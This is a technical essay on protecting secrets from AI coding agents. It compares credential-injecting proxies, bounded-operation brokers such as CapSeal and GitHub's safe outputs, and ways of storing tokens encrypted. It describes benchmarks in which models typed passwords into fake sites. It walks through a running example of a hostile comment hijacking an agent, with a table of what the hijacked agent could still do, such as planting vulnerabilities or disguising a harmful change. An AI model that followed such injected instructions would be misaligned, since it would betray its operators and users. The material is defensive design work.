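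In one part of the test, with 512 scenarios, the user gave the model a link and asked it to log in. Half the scenarios were fake and half were genuine. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest leak rate, leaking data in 19.9% of the fake cases, and Llama 3.1 8B had the highest, at 76.7%. In another part, with 256 scenarios, the model was asked only to sort an inbox, not to log in. Every model leaked less often there, but mostly because it did less. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 leaked data in 1.8% of the fake cases but failed to complete 88.3% of the genuine ones.

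The models leaked passwords most often over unencrypted connections, where anyone along the network path can read the password. When users asked the models to log in at the correct host over plain HTTP, all seven leaked in more than 80% of cases. These cases account for more than half of Sonnet 5's leaks, and without them its leak rate would be about 10%. The overall leak rates therefore make the better models look somewhat easier to fool with a fake website than they are.

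Giving the models the official domain and telling them to compare it before entering anything reduced leaks but did not eliminate them. GPT-5-mini's leaks fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and it also completed more of the genuine logins. Sonnet 5's fell from 31.2% to 12.5%, the rate of a model that always leaks on one sign in eight and never on the others. The models apparently compared the domain name but ignored the missing encryption.

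Code can check both every time. Docker's proxy doesn't add stored credentials to plain HTTP requests, so the mistake every model made would not release them. An urgent email or a convincing fake page doesn't affect the check either. Ahmed and colleagues' results are good evidence against leaving the check to the model, but they didn't test a proxy. Even their strictest vault rule was only an instruction in the prompt, and their models typed passwords into web forms, which a proxy that writes headers can't do.

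Blocking the wrong destination also leaves the original task undone. In a third set of scenarios, a fake message concerned a real bill or account problem, and the model could find the correct address elsewhere. The best model, GPT-5-mini, logged in at the correct address without leaking in 27.7% of cases. Opus 4.8 never leaked, but it didn't complete the task in any case.

Destination binding protects the secret but not the rest of the data in the sandbox. Deno allows connections to any host unless the developer restricts them, so a hijacked agent could send a company's source code to an attacker. OpenAI's containers start with no network access, and the company tells developers to approve only domains that attackers can't use to receive data. That advice is hard to follow for GitHub, because the coding agent needs access to it and an attacker can open an account there.

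### Corvic's test of its own vault

Kenney and colleagues tested their own company's vault on 27 September 2026. They ran code inside Corvic's sandbox and gave it access to one connector at a time. A connector is a stored record that links a secret to a service's address and to the part of the request where the secret belongs. The two connectors were for GitHub and FRED, an economic data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

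Each of the 16 probes had an expected result set in advance. As a positive control, the code had to make a GitHub call that works only with a credential. As negative controls, it contacted three services that repeat back whatever they receive, which were expected to show no credential, and OpenAI's API, which was expected to refuse access. Both kinds of control are necessary. Without the positive control, a setup in which every call failed would have seemed to hide the secret well.

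All 16 probes gave the expected result. GitHub recognised the caller even though the code contained no credential. None of the three services repeated a token back, and OpenAI's API reported that authentication was missing. A search of the sandbox's 20 environment variables and 12 places where credentials are often stored found no secret.

The FRED connector didn't work because someone had configured it to send the key in the `Authorization` header, while FRED expects it as a parameter in the web address. FRED returned a missing-key error. Nothing leaked, and this was scored separately from security, so it doesn't count as a failure among the 16. It does weaken half of the experiment, because only the GitHub run showed a credential working at its proper destination and staying absent elsewhere.

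The paper acknowledges that its experiment did not cover redirects from one site to another, or DNS rebinding, in which an attacker changes the machine that an approved name points to. The experiment also left out MCP sessions, browser tools, the capture of refreshed tokens, and an approved service that an attacker has taken over. It did not examine how the vault encrypts secrets, separates customers, records access or deletes data. The search relied on common token formats, so it could have missed an unusual one. The experiment shows that the basic mechanism worked on one day with one service. I would expect a determined attacker to start with redirects or rebinding.

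### Where writing a header isn't enough

The FRED case was easy to fix, because the key only had to go somewhere else in the request. Request signatures are harder. Amazon's cloud, among others, doesn't want the secret key itself. The program uses the key to compute a signature over the request, roughly

*s* = HMAC(*k*, method ‖ path ‖ headers ‖ hash of the body)

where *k* is derived from the secret, HMAC is a standard function for computing such signatures, and ‖ means joining the parts together. If the program signs with a placeholder, the signature is wrong, and the request contains no placeholder for the proxy to replace. The proxy has to discard the signature and compute a new one over the finished request, which requires code written for that particular scheme.

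Most databases don't use HTTP. A PostgreSQL server typically sends a random challenge, and the client proves that it knows the password by computing the right answer, so the proxy would have to speak PostgreSQL's own protocol and complete the login itself. AWS's *Use secrets safely with AI Coding Agents* instead describes a wrapper that puts the password into a command just before running it. This keeps the password out of the prompt, but not out of the process that the agent started. A hijacked agent could presumably use the wrapper to run a command that prints the password.

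SSH, an encrypted protocol that many developers use for Git, has no header to rewrite either. Infisical's proxy doesn't support it, and the setup in Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub* accepts only HTTPS repository addresses. Docker can connect the sandbox to an SSH agent, a program on the user's computer that keeps private keys and signs with them on request. Infisical removes that connection because a program that can obtain signatures can log in as the user without reading a key. For the coding agent, HTTPS is the simpler choice, since GitHub supports it and the proxy can check each push.

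Some programs will also reject the proxy's certificate. A program with a pinned certificate accepts only the one its developers chose in advance, so it refuses the proxy's. The operator must then change the program or let its traffic through untouched, without a credential. On a Mac, `gh` has a milder version of the problem because it ignores the usual certificate settings and checks the system's own list. Infisical gets around this by adding its certificate to the user's keychain, but `gh` doesn't work if the user declines.

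Anthropic's deployment guide suggests a custom tool for services where interception doesn't work well. The agent sends the tool an instruction, and a program outside the sandbox makes the authenticated call itself, in whatever protocol the service requires. This avoids having to decrypt the agent's traffic or install a certificate. But someone has to write a tool for each service and decide which instructions it will accept.

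## Letting the broker perform only defined operations

A custom tool outside the sandbox lets the operator decide in advance what the agent can do with a secret. In the running example, the coding agent would ask a credential broker to open a pull request, instead of writing its own request to GitHub for a proxy to complete. The agent would supply only a title, a description and the changed code, and the broker would write the request, add the token and send it. Opening a pull request this way is a bounded operation, meaning that the operator has limited its target, parameters and output beforehand.

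A credential-injecting proxy hides the token but leaves most other choices to the agent. The coding agent needs write access to the repository's contents and pull requests. Those permissions also cover deleting branches, closing other people's pull requests and merging its own. A proxy that adds the token to every request to `api.github.com` lets a hijacked agent do all of this, unless the repository's rules prevent it.

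Rules about methods and paths help only partly. GitHub's GraphQL interface, one of its two main programming interfaces, uses the same address and method for every operation, and `gh` opens pull requests through it. A request to open a pull request therefore differs from a request to merge one only in its body, which a simple proxy doesn't examine. Cloudflare's handlers could examine it, but a developer who writes a handler that identifies and checks each operation has more or less built a broker.

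Mistakes are also less dangerous when the operator lists what is permitted. If the list lacks an operation the agent needs, the task fails and someone notices, whereas a dangerous path that a proxy's rules fail to block goes unnoticed until an attacker uses it. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft for agents that run in GitHub workflows, adds that software can inspect, log or change a declared operation before it takes effect. This isn't possible when an agent runs a command directly.

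### Older services that use a key for the caller

The idea is much older than AI agents. One example is ssh-agent, the usual version of the key-holding program that Docker can connect to a sandbox. Miller's *Secure Shell (SSH) Agent Protocol* made ssh-agent's long-established protocol an internet standard in May 2026. To log in to a server, the SSH client sends ssh-agent the data to sign and the public half of the key to use. ssh-agent replies with a signature, which the client passes to the server. Other messages add keys, delete them or list their public halves, but the standard defines none that returns a private key.

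Smart cards and hardware security modules, which are built to hold keys, work similarly. Programs commonly use them through the PKCS #11 interface. According to OASIS's *PKCS #11 Cryptographic Token Interface Usage Guide Version 2.40* (2014), a key marked "sensitive" can't leave the device in plaintext, and one marked "unextractable" can't leave it even in encrypted form. Programs can still have the device sign or decrypt with either kind of key.

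The secret store Vault offers the same kind of service over a network. According to HashiCorp's *Transit secrets engine*, a program sends data and the name of a key, and Vault returns the data encrypted, decrypted or signed. Access rules apply to each named key, so an operator can let an application decrypt only its own records.

Vault's rewrap operation takes data encrypted with an old version of a key, decrypts it internally, encrypts it with the newest version and returns only the new ciphertext. HashiCorp suggests that an operator could let even an almost untrusted process do this, because the process never sees the plaintext. Permission to decrypt is far more dangerous. A hijacked program with that permission can read everything encrypted with the key, although it never learns the key.

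These services prevent copying much better than they prevent misuse. Miller warns that an attacker with access to ssh-agent may still succeed in "stealing use of those keys". OASIS likewise notes that once a user has logged in to a device, PKCS #11 doesn't restrict which of the device's operations they perform. (Some attackers can even work out a key from the answers to permitted requests.)

An AI agent on a developer's computer can easily end up with this kind of access. Programs request signatures through a local connection point called the ssh-agent socket, which they find through an environment variable. OpenBSD's *SSH-AGENT(1)*, the program's manual, says that only the current user can reach the socket but that another process of the same user can easily abuse it. A coding agent started from the developer's command line is such a process, so Infisical removes the connection.

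Signing and encryption services also don't directly solve the GitHub problem, because the coding agent's token is a bearer token, which must be sent to GitHub whole. If the operator encrypted the token with Vault and let the agent decrypt it, the agent would get the token back. *Tokenized Tokens*, Fly.io's account of building the Tokenizer proxy, says that most secrets for outside services work the same way as bearer tokens. Vault can call a few known services itself or sign a web address for Amazon's cloud, and Fly.io thinks these features are hard to improve on where they exist. For a bearer token, the nearest equivalent to a signing service is therefore a broker that makes the whole call.

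### Why a signing service is hard to limit

OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH software, shows how much work it takes to restrict signatures. A user can forward ssh-agent, which lets programs on a remote machine request signatures from the user's laptop. An attacker who controls the remote machine can then log in to any server that accepts the agent's keys. *SSH agent restriction* (Miller, 2022) reports that attackers frequently exploit this. Users could already make keys expire or require confirmation for each signature, but they seldom did. The confirmation window also couldn't show which server the login was for, so an attacker could send a request when the user expected one.

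OpenSSH 8.9 therefore let users list the servers that each key may log in to, and the intermediate machines it may pass through. To enforce the list, ssh-agent has to parse each login request before signing it. When the SSH client connects to a server, it first sends ssh-agent a message, signed by the server, that ties the connection to the server's host key (the public key that identifies it). The login request also contains the host key. ssh-agent compares this key with the user's list and signs only if it finds a match.

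This required changes to ssh-agent, the tool that loads keys and the SSH client. For logins through an intermediate machine, the destination server also needs an update. The restriction worked only for logins because other signed data doesn't identify a destination. A restricted key therefore couldn't sign Git commits. An attacker who controlled an approved intermediate machine could still use the keys to reach the approved servers beyond it.

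Even a perfect check of the destination applies only to the login. ssh-agent signs the login request but does not receive the commands that follow, so a hijacked coding agent with access to one server could run any command there that the user's account permits.

### CapSeal, from registration to audit

CapSeal is a research prototype that applies bounded operations to both web requests and SSH commands. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, describe a broker that runs on the same computer as the agent but in a separate process. To the agent it looks like an ordinary set of MCP tools. A request goes through six stages:

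1. **Registration.** The agent's software opens a session over a local socket. The broker asks the operating system which process is at the other end, so a process can't pretend to be another one.
2. **Capability request.** The agent states what it intends to do, gives the name of the secret it needs and proposes a scope, such as one method, host and path.
3. **Policy check.** The broker compares the proposal with its rules, and then grants it, refuses it or requires further approval. If it grants the request, the agent receives a handle, which is an identifier for this one permission.
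4. **Invocation.** The agent sends the handle and the content of its request, along with a sequence number, a one-time random value and a timestamp. The broker checks that the session is active, that the handle is still valid, that the message isn't a repeat and that the agent hasn't used up its quota of calls.
5. **Execution.** The broker checks the content against the granted scope, adds the secret, performs the action and removes any credentials from the answer.
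6. **Audit.** The broker records the event in a log that reveals later tampering, and it can produce a cryptographic proof that the record is intact.

The capability request resembles the task request envelope in Hartman's draft. But Hartman's broker would give the agent a token to use with GitHub directly, while CapSeal gives it a handle that works only in the same session, over the same local connection. If the hostile comment in the running example got the agent to publish its handle, a stranger couldn't use it.

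The agent proposes its own scope, so much depends on the policy check. A hijacked agent can request permission to delete a branch as easily as permission to open a pull request. Jin and colleagues explain that the broker can consult an outside policy service and refuses the request if that service doesn't respond, but they don't say what a good policy would contain. For an agent with one job, the safest option is probably to let it choose only from a short list of scopes written by the operator.

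*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a stricter arrangement for changes to cloud systems. A separate system approves a single action and signs a certificate that states the operation, the target and the parameters. The broker acts only if the later request matches the certificate and the target hasn't changed in the meantime. In the paper's example, an agent has approval to open port 443 in a firewall for a range of internal addresses. If someone decommissions that part of the network before the agent acts, the broker refuses the request.

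Each certificate works only once. If the broker crashes when it may already have started the action, it treats the certificate as used, and the agent has to apply again. The broker also refuses any action whose limits neither it nor the target service can enforce. Under this rule, it couldn't issue a token like the one in Hartman's Slack example, where the policy allows one channel but the permission covers others. The broker itself would have to check the channel for every message.

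Neither design helps if the agent has another way to reach the service. A GitHub token left in a configuration file would let the coding agent bypass the broker. He and Yu state that their guarantees hold only if agents have no lasting credentials and the target rejects changes that don't come through the broker.

### What CapSeal checks

Jin and colleagues distinguish their HTTP component from a general proxy, which they say would still let an agent redirect requests, change their content or smuggle credentials through loosely checked parameters. The broker compares the method, host and path with the granted scope. It limits body size, accepts only listed headers and rejects any request in which the agent supplies its own authorization header. It also checks the body against a schema of permitted fields and their types. If any check fails, the broker refuses the request before using the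 secret.

For a pull request, a schema could require the title and description to be text and accept only `main` as the target branch. But JSON Type Definition, the standard notation that CapSeal uses for schemas, can't require a branch name to begin with `agent/` or limit a title to 120 characters, so the broker would need extra code for those rules. A schema also can't check whether a description is honest.

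For SSH, the capability specifies the server and the user account. The command must begin with an approved template and can have only a limited number of arguments. The broker forbids forwarding and cuts off output above a set size. In one test's sample request, the limits are three arguments and 2,048 bytes of output.

The broker also compares the server's host key with one pinned in the capability, so an attacker who redirects the server's name to another machine doesn't receive the command. As printed, the sample request's pin is `ssh-ed25519`, which is the name of a key type and doesn't identify any particular server. The pin should be the server's actual key or its fingerprint.

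Jin and colleagues considered offering the agent a signing service but chose to have the broker run the SSH command. They argue that a signing service would still give the agent a powerful general channel, whose security would depend on forwarding limits that are difficult to enforce. The history of ssh-agent supports their argument, since OpenSSH needed several protocol changes just to restrict the destination. A broker that runs the command can also check it, but workflows built around a forwarded ssh-agent have to change.

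### The pull request as a bounded operation

For the coding agent, the operator could define a single operation like this:

```
operation:      open_pull_request
repository:     example/app             (fixed)
new branch:     agent/fix-*             (agent supplies the ending)
target branch:  main                    (fixed)
title:          text, up to 120 characters
description:    text, up to 5,000 characters
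changes:        up to 20 files and 100 KB, none under .github/
quota:          1 call per task
returns:        number and address of the pull request
```

The agent edits files in its sandbox and submits the changes as a patch, so it doesn't need permission to push. The broker checks the patch, creates the branch, pushes it and opens the pull request.

GitHub has built a system much like this for AI agents in its workflows. The agent runs with a read-only token. To open a pull request, it calls a tool that checks the structure of the request and writes it to a file. After the agent finishes, a separate job with write permission reads the file, applies the patch to a new branch and opens the pull request. The two jobs communicate only through stored files, and the write token never enters the agent's environment.

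By default, the agent can open one pull request per run, with at most 100 changed files and 1,024 KB of changes, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*. The pull request is a draft unless the operator decides otherwise, and the agent can't override that setting. The job ignores the agent's request for a different target branch unless the operator has approved a matching pattern. It also refuses patches that change lists of software dependencies, instructions for AI agents, or anything in `.github/`, where the repository's workflows are stored.

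Pull requests created this way don't start the project's automatic tests by default. This partly addresses Anthropic's worry that a capable model with permission to push code could use that permission to get the deployment keys on a build server. The danger returns if the operator turns the tests on and the server running them holds such keys.

By default, if the job can't create the pull request, it opens an issue instead, which is a second operation and requires another permission. An operator who wants to allow only pull requests has to turn off this fallback.

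Suppose that the stranger's comment has taken over the coding agent completely. With the operation defined above, the results would be:

| The comment tells the agent to | Result |
|---|---|
| Copy the token for writing into the description | Fails, because only the broker has the token |
| Push directly to `main` | Refused, because the broker pushes only to new `agent/fix-*` branches |
| Open the pull request in the attacker's repository | Refused, because the repository is fixed |
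| Merge the pull request or delete a branch | Refused, because no such operation exists |
| Open 500 pull requests | One succeeds and 499 fail |
| Change the workflows in `.github/` | Refused, because the patch touches a forbidden directory |
| Add a vulnerability to the application | Permitted |
| Copy confidential text from the sandbox into the description | Permitted, up to 5,000 characters |
| Describe a harmful change as a routine fix | Permitted |

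The broker permits the last three because they have the same form as legitimate work. GitHub acknowledges that an agent in its own system can still produce inappropriate content that looks legitimate, as long as it stays within the limits. GitHub's software removes suspicious links and text that looks like a credential, and the company recommends monitoring and periodic review for the rest.

GitHub's agent still holds one credential, the token for reading the repository. If the repository is private and the token leaks, a thief could download the code until the token expires. GitHub puts the agent behind a firewall, which makes such a leak harder. A stricter broker could keep this token too and offer reading as another operation.

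### What CapSeal's tests measured

Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two baselines in which the agent had direct access to the secret. For both HTTP and SSH, they ran a legitimate task, a prompt that tried to extract the credential, and a prompt that tried to use it outside its permitted scope. Scripts ran every test with fixed prompts against local servers.

| Measure | Direct access (both baselines) | CapSeal |
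|---|---|---|
| HTTP key leakage | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| SSH key leakage | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Unauthorized use, HTTP | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Unauthorized use, SSH | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Legitimate tasks completed, HTTP and SSH | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The only difference is in HTTP key leakage, where the baselines exposed the key in every trial and CapSeal never did. The baselines' consistent failure suggests that the setup made a leak almost inevitable, so their rate is weak evidence of how often a real agent would reveal a key. The test does confirm that CapSeal kept the key out of what the agent could see. A credential-injecting proxy would presumably also have scored 0.000, but the security tests didn't include one.

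The SSH leakage test shows no benefit, because the baselines didn't leak either. The tests of unauthorized use are more disappointing, since preventing such use is the main reason to choose bounded operations over a proxy. No attempt succeeded in any system, including the two with no broker, so either the prompts didn't produce the forbidden requests or something else stopped them. The confidence interval is 0 to 0.037, which corresponds to about 100 trials for each system and task. More trials of the same kind wouldn't help, because a useful test needs attacks that succeed against an ordinary proxy, such as a request to merge a pull request with a token that allows it.

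The broker adds very little delay. Median HTTP latency rose from 0.160 to 0.309 milliseconds, and median SSH latency from 7.470 to 7.678 milliseconds. The HTTP figure nearly doubled only because the test server was on the same machine, where calls are very fast. A call to GitHub over the internet usually takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds, so an extra 0.149 milliseconds would be hard to notice. The SSH measurements used a connection that was already open, so they exclude login time.

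### The work of defining operations

People usually object to bounded operations because someone has to define them for every service. Fly.io considered building a small trusted program of a couple of hundred lines for each kind of secret. *Tokenized Tokens* calls this a good approach but "a drag" for a large application that uses many services. Fly.io built Tokenizer instead, because a general proxy can add a secret to almost any web request without service-specific code.

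Fly.io, though, wanted to keep secrets away from its main web application in case an attacker found a vulnerability there. The application's normal requests came from code its own developers had written. Checking the request matters more with a coding agent, which decides what to send after reading a stranger's comment.

Judging by GitHub's system, a thorough version takes a lot of work. GitHub's documentation describes nine operations for pull requests alone, and the sample configuration for creating a pull request has 24 settings. Several handle ordinary complications, such as a run that produces no changes or a branch name that already exists. The specification had reached version 1.29.8 by October 2026 and is still a draft.

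CapSeal reduces this work by using one general component for all HTTP services. To add an operation, the operator writes a scope and a schema instead of a program. Many services, including GitHub, publish machine-readable descriptions of their interfaces, from which a developer could generate much of the schema. A coding agent could write it too, but a person should check the result, since METR's theft began with a fault in largely AI-written code. Someone still has to decide which branches, files and quantities are acceptable, because that depends on the task and not on the service.

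Bounded operations can also make an agent less flexible. GitHub carries out the agent's requests only after the agent has finished, so the agent can't open an issue and use the result to decide what to do next. *Chain agentic workflows together*, advice from the software consultancy SSW, recommends splitting such tasks into separate workflows. For simple links between steps, GitHub lets an agent use a temporary identifier to refer to an issue that doesn't exist yet. The limitation comes from GitHub delaying the actions. CapSeal performs each one immediately and returns the result, so the agent can continue from there.

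Exploratory work is harder to accommodate. An agent investigating an unfamiliar fault may need to make requests that nobody predicted, and an operator could spend more time adding operations than the agent saves. A reasonable compromise is to define operations only for changes and let the agent send read requests through a general proxy with a read-only token. Most unpredictable requests in an investigation are reads, and the changes an agent needs to make are usually few and known in advance.

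Operators will also be tempted to add a broad operation when a narrow one gets in the way. An operation that runs any command or calls any path gives the agent the same freedom as a proxy, even though the broker still checks the session and the quota. GitHub lets operators give an agent's workflow direct write permission, but warns that this creates a separate trust boundary. A coding agent with that permission could push to any unprotected branch, whatever limits the operator had set on its pull requests.

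## Storing encrypted secrets beside other data or in a separate store

Suppose a company offers the coding agent from the running example to several hundred customers, or tenants, and its broker must store the long-lived GitHub token that each has provided. The company's web application already keeps the tenants' names, repositories and settings in a database. The company could encrypt the tokens and store them in that database, or put them in a separate secret store such as Vault.

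The location of the encrypted tokens matters less than which programs can decrypt them. For instance, a company can keep the encrypted tokens in its main database and give the decryption key only to the broker.

### What one database makes easier

A database can group several changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. If the connection and its token are in the same database, the application can delete both in one transaction when a tenant disconnects its GitHub account. With two stores, a crash between the two deletions can leave a working token in the secret store after the connection disappears from the tenant's settings page. The tenant then sees nothing to revoke, so the token may stay valid for years. A cleanup job can find these tokens, but someone has to write and monitor it.

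The company also needs only one set of permissions. The rule that stops one tenant from reading another's repositories can cover the tokens too. A separate store needs its own version of that rule, and the two versions can become inconsistent. The company also doesn't have to install, patch and monitor a second service, or risk an outage of that service stopping the agents.

According to *Tokenized Tokens*, encrypting secrets in the application's database with a key from its environment is probably the most common method, and it can work for applications that are new or not very sensitive. The main drawback is that the whole application can decrypt every secret. Fly.io's main application, built with the web framework Ruby on Rails, was the part of its system that the company felt least confident of defending. A serious vulnerability in Rails, or in any library the application loads, could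 give an attacker the key and all the secrets.

### What a separate store adds

A secret store can limit each program to the secrets it needs, so a billing program that shares the application's database could not read GitHub tokens. The store also records which program read which secret and when. After a break-in, the company can use that record to decide which tokens to replace first. Tokens are also easier to replace because programs fetch the current value from one place.

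A separate store also lets the company restrict decryption to a small broker program. Two engineers could review the broker in a few days, whereas a web application may load hundreds of libraries, most of which nobody on the team has read. This helps only if the application stops reading the tokens. If it fetches them from Vault in plaintext, an attacker who takes over the application can do the same.

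### Envelope encryption, with one record

Both arrangements usually rely on envelope encryption, which means encrypting data with one key and encrypting that key with a second key held elsewhere. Engineers call them the data key and the wrapping key. When tenant 42 hands over its GitHub token *S*, the broker could store it as follows:

1. The broker generates a random 256-bit data key *K* for this token only.
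2. It chooses a nonce *N*, a number that it must never use twice with the same key.
3. It assembles the associated data *A*, which names the tenant, the database row and the token's purpose. Encryption doesn't hide these details, but it does tie them to the token.
4. It encrypts the token with AES-GCM, a widely used method:

   (*C*, *T*) = AES-GCM(*K*, *N*, *A*, *S*)

   Here *C* is the ciphertext and *T* is a tag, a short value that nobody can compute without the data key.
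5. It sends *K* to a key service, which encrypts it with the wrapping key and returns the result, *W*. The wrapping key never leaves the key service.
6. It erases *S* and *K* from memory and saves the rest:

```
tenant:             42
row:                credentials/9107
purpose:            open_pull_request
ciphertext and tag: C, T
nonce:              N
wrapped data key:   W
wrapping key:       broker-2026-12   (only its name)
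```

To use the token, the broker has the key service decrypt *W*, then uses the resulting data key to decrypt *C*. The broker must supply the same associated data that was used for encryption. If the tenant, row or purpose differs by even one character, the tag doesn't match and decryption fails.

The second key prevents someone who copies the database from decrypting anything without access to the key service. The service can log every request, limit how many are made, and refuse them all once the company discovers a theft. Replacing the wrapping key also takes little work, because the company has to re-encrypt only the small data keys.

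Reusing a nonce with the same key can reveal the encrypted data. According to Paragon Initiative Enterprises' *Security Properties and Threat Model for CipherSweet*, documentation for a library that encrypts database fields, the best practical attacks on the AES mode underlying AES-GCM depend on such reuse. Using a new data key for every token avoids the problem. AWS's own encryption library similarly derives a new key for each message using a random 256-bit value. It then splits the message into 4-kilobyte frames, each easily large enough for a GitHub token, and builds each nonce from the frame's number.

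### The swap attack

Associated data prevents attackers from swapping encrypted values between records, which they could otherwise do without breaking the encryption. The AWS security blog gives the example of a shared address book that contains encrypted postal addresses. Mallory, a user who can change the database but has no key, swaps her encrypted address with that of another user, Alice. Both addresses still decrypt correctly, so the application shows Mallory where Alice lives and sends Alice's orders to Mallory.

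With access tokens, the attack is more serious. Suppose Mallory is tenant 17 and has found a flaw that lets her write to the company's database. She copies *C*, *T*, *N* and *W* from tenant 42's row into her own and asks the coding agent to fix a bug in tenant 42's private repository. The broker looks up her row, finds a token that decrypts without error and uses it. Limiting the token to GitHub's servers doesn't help, because the request does go to GitHub. If the broker also reads the name of the permitted repository from her row, she can change that too.

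She could also copy in the other direction, putting her own key in tenant 42's row. If the key alone determines the account, as with many AI model providers, tenant 42's agent would then send its work to an account she controls.

The associated data stops both attacks. When Mallory makes her request, the broker supplies tenant 17 and her row number, but the copied token belongs to tenant 42 and another row, so the decryption fails. The broker must take the tenant number from Mallory's signed-in session, because if it reads the number from the database, she can write 42 there.

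AWS recommends including enough information to identify the record's location uniquely, because an attacker could otherwise move a whole record to another table. The token's purpose should be included too. A tenant may have stored a read-only token for the agent and a powerful one for deployment, and without the purpose, an attacker could replace the read-only token with the powerful one.

Associated data doesn't stop someone from restoring an older record to the same row. Restoring one does little harm if the company has revoked the older token, but is dangerous if the token still works. Because AWS writes the associated data to its audit logs in plaintext, tenant numbers are a better choice than names or email addresses.

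Moving the tokens to a separate store doesn't solve the problem by itself. The application's database would then contain a reference such as `tenants/42/github`, and Mallory could copy the reference instead of the ciphertext. If the application uses one login to the store for all tenants, the store can't detect that a request comes from the wrong tenant. Wherever the tokens are stored, the broker or the store has to check the tenant.

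### Fly.io's four approaches

Besides encrypting secrets in the application's database, *Tokenized Tokens* describes three approaches that Fly.io considered or adopted.

Fly.io keeps its customers' secrets, such as database passwords, in Vault. Its Rails application can write these secrets but not read them. An attacker who took over Rails could overwrite customers' secrets and interrupt their services, but couldn't easily copy the stored values. New secrets would presumably still be exposed while customers were entering them. This works because Rails never needs to use the secrets. A separate program, the orchestrator, reads them from Vault and puts them in the environment of the customer's virtual machine. An AI agent running on that machine can therefore read the secrets, even though Rails can't.

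Rails did need to use other secrets, including access tokens for outside services. Fly.io considered writing a small program for each kind of secret, which would have kept these tokens out of Rails.

Fly.io built Tokenizer to get the same separation with one program. Tokenizer is a proxy with a public key that can only encrypt and a private key that can decrypt. When Fly.io obtains a token for an outside service, it encrypts the token with the public key, and the Rails application stores the result in its ordinary database. Fly.io keeps the convenience of one database, but the application can't decrypt the tokens because only Tokenizer has the private key.

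The sealed value also contains rules for its own use. According to Tokenizer's documentation on pkg.go.dev (2023), these include:

- the token itself;
- a fingerprint of the password that a client must present to use it;
- the header in which the token belongs;
- optionally, a list of allowed hosts.

To call an outside service, Rails sends its request through Tokenizer, with the sealed value in one header and the client password in another. Tokenizer decrypts the value, checks the password and the destination, adds the token to the request and forwards it over an encrypted connection.

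The list of allowed hosts is Tokenizer's form of destination binding, and should not really be optional. Keeping the list inside the sealed value is good because someone who can only write to the database can't change it. If a broker reads the approved host from an unprotected column, that person can enter their own server and have the broker send it the secret. A company that uses envelope encryption can prevent this by including the host in the associated data.

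Tokenizer's sealed values separate tenants less well. In the 2023 version, they bind a token to a password and a set of hosts, but not to a tenant or a row. If the application uses the same password for every tenant, Mallory's swap also works here. To prevent this, the application would need a different password for each tenant and would have to choose it based on the signed-in session.

Tokenizer also keeps no records of its own, which makes it easy to deploy but means it can't detect when a tenant has deleted a token. A copied sealed value therefore still works after the deletion for anyone who can reach Tokenizer with the right password, until someone revokes the token at the outside service or replaces Tokenizer's key.

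Tokens still needed protection when they first arrived. When a user signs in to Fly.io with Google, Google issues an access token through OAuth, the usual system for granting one website access to an account on another. If Rails handled this exchange, it would briefly hold the token in plaintext. Fly.io therefore wrote a second program, SSOkenizer, which conducts the exchange, seals the token with Tokenizer's public key and passes only the sealed value to Rails. It was then easy to add other login providers.

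Fly.io designed all this for a web application, but it also suits AI agents. In *Sprites + Tokenizer*, a post on Fly.io's community forum, a user proposes it for Sprites, the company's sandboxes, so that code in a sandbox can call GitHub or OpenAI without holding a secret. The agent's programs would have to send their requests to Tokenizer as unencrypted HTTP over a private network. This avoids installing a certificate in the sandbox, but a program such as `gh`, which makes its own encrypted connection to GitHub, would need changes to work.

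### What four attackers gain

The table compares three arrangements. In the first two, the encrypted tokens are in the application's database. For all three, we assume that the attacker hasn't broken into the key service, the proxy or the store itself. Such a break-in needs separate discussion.

| Attacker | Application has the key | Only a proxy like Tokenizer has the key | Separate store that the application can read |
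|---|---|---|---|
| Can read the database | Ciphertext | Sealed values | References to secrets |
| Can change the database | Use of another tenant's token, unless associated data prevents it | Use of another tenant's token, unless each tenant has its own proxy password | Use of another tenant's token, unless someone checks the tenant |
| Takes over the application | A copy of every token | Use of every token at its allowed hosts, while the attack lasts | A copy of every token the application may read, with a record of each access |
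| Steals the application's backup | Ciphertext, or every token if the backup also contains the key | Sealed values | References to secrets |

Someone who can only read the database gains little in any of these arrangements if the key isn't there too. CipherSweet's threat model assumes that the database runs on a different machine from the application and never receives the keys. The company should also encrypt each token before sending it to the database. *Why Your Encrypted Database Is Not Secure* (Grubbs, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) showed that a snapshot of a real database system contains information about past queries, which the security claims for many encrypted databases didn't account for. If the application sent a token in plaintext for the database to encrypt, a snapshot might therefore contain the plaintext token.

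If someone can change the database, it makes almost no difference whether encrypted secrets are stored beside other data or separately. The swap's success depends on whether the broker checks the tenant, and a company can get that check right or wrong with either arrangement.

The arrangements differ most when an attacker takes over the application. If the application can decrypt the secrets, the attacker can too. Keeping the wrapping key in a separate key service helps somewhat, because the attacker has to request each data key individually and leaves a record. But the application normally makes thousands of these requests a day, so the theft may not stand out. With Tokenizer and the other proxy designs, the attacker can misuse the tokens but not steal them.

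An attacker who steals a backup has unlimited time to try to decrypt any tokens in it. Keeping tokens in a separate store has the advantage of leaving them out of the application's backup, but the store has backups too. The next section covers what a backup should leave out.

### CircleCI: keys in a running process

CircleCI builds, tests and deploys software for other companies, so it stores the secrets their deployments need. CircleCI (2023) reported that malware infected an engineer's laptop on 16 December 2022 and copied a session cookie, which let the attacker act as the engineer without passing the two-factor login again. The engineer's job included creating access tokens for production systems. On 22 December, the attacker copied data from several databases and stores, including customers' environment variables, tokens and keys.

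All of the stolen data was encrypted in storage, but the attacker also extracted encryption keys from a running process and could potentially have used them to decrypt it. A program that decrypts data needs the key in its memory, at least briefly, and an attacker with enough access to the machine can read the key there.

The incident is strong evidence that encryption at rest doesn't protect against someone who takes over the system that decrypts. It is weaker evidence on whether a separate store is better, because the attacker reached more than one store and CircleCI didn't explain whether the keys were data keys or wrapping keys. If the wrapping keys had been in a key service that never releases them, the attacker would have found only data keys in memory and would have had to request the rest from the service. A smaller decrypting program, accessible to fewer engineers, would also have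 been harder to reach. The breach doesn't show that either measure would have stopped an attacker who could create production access tokens.

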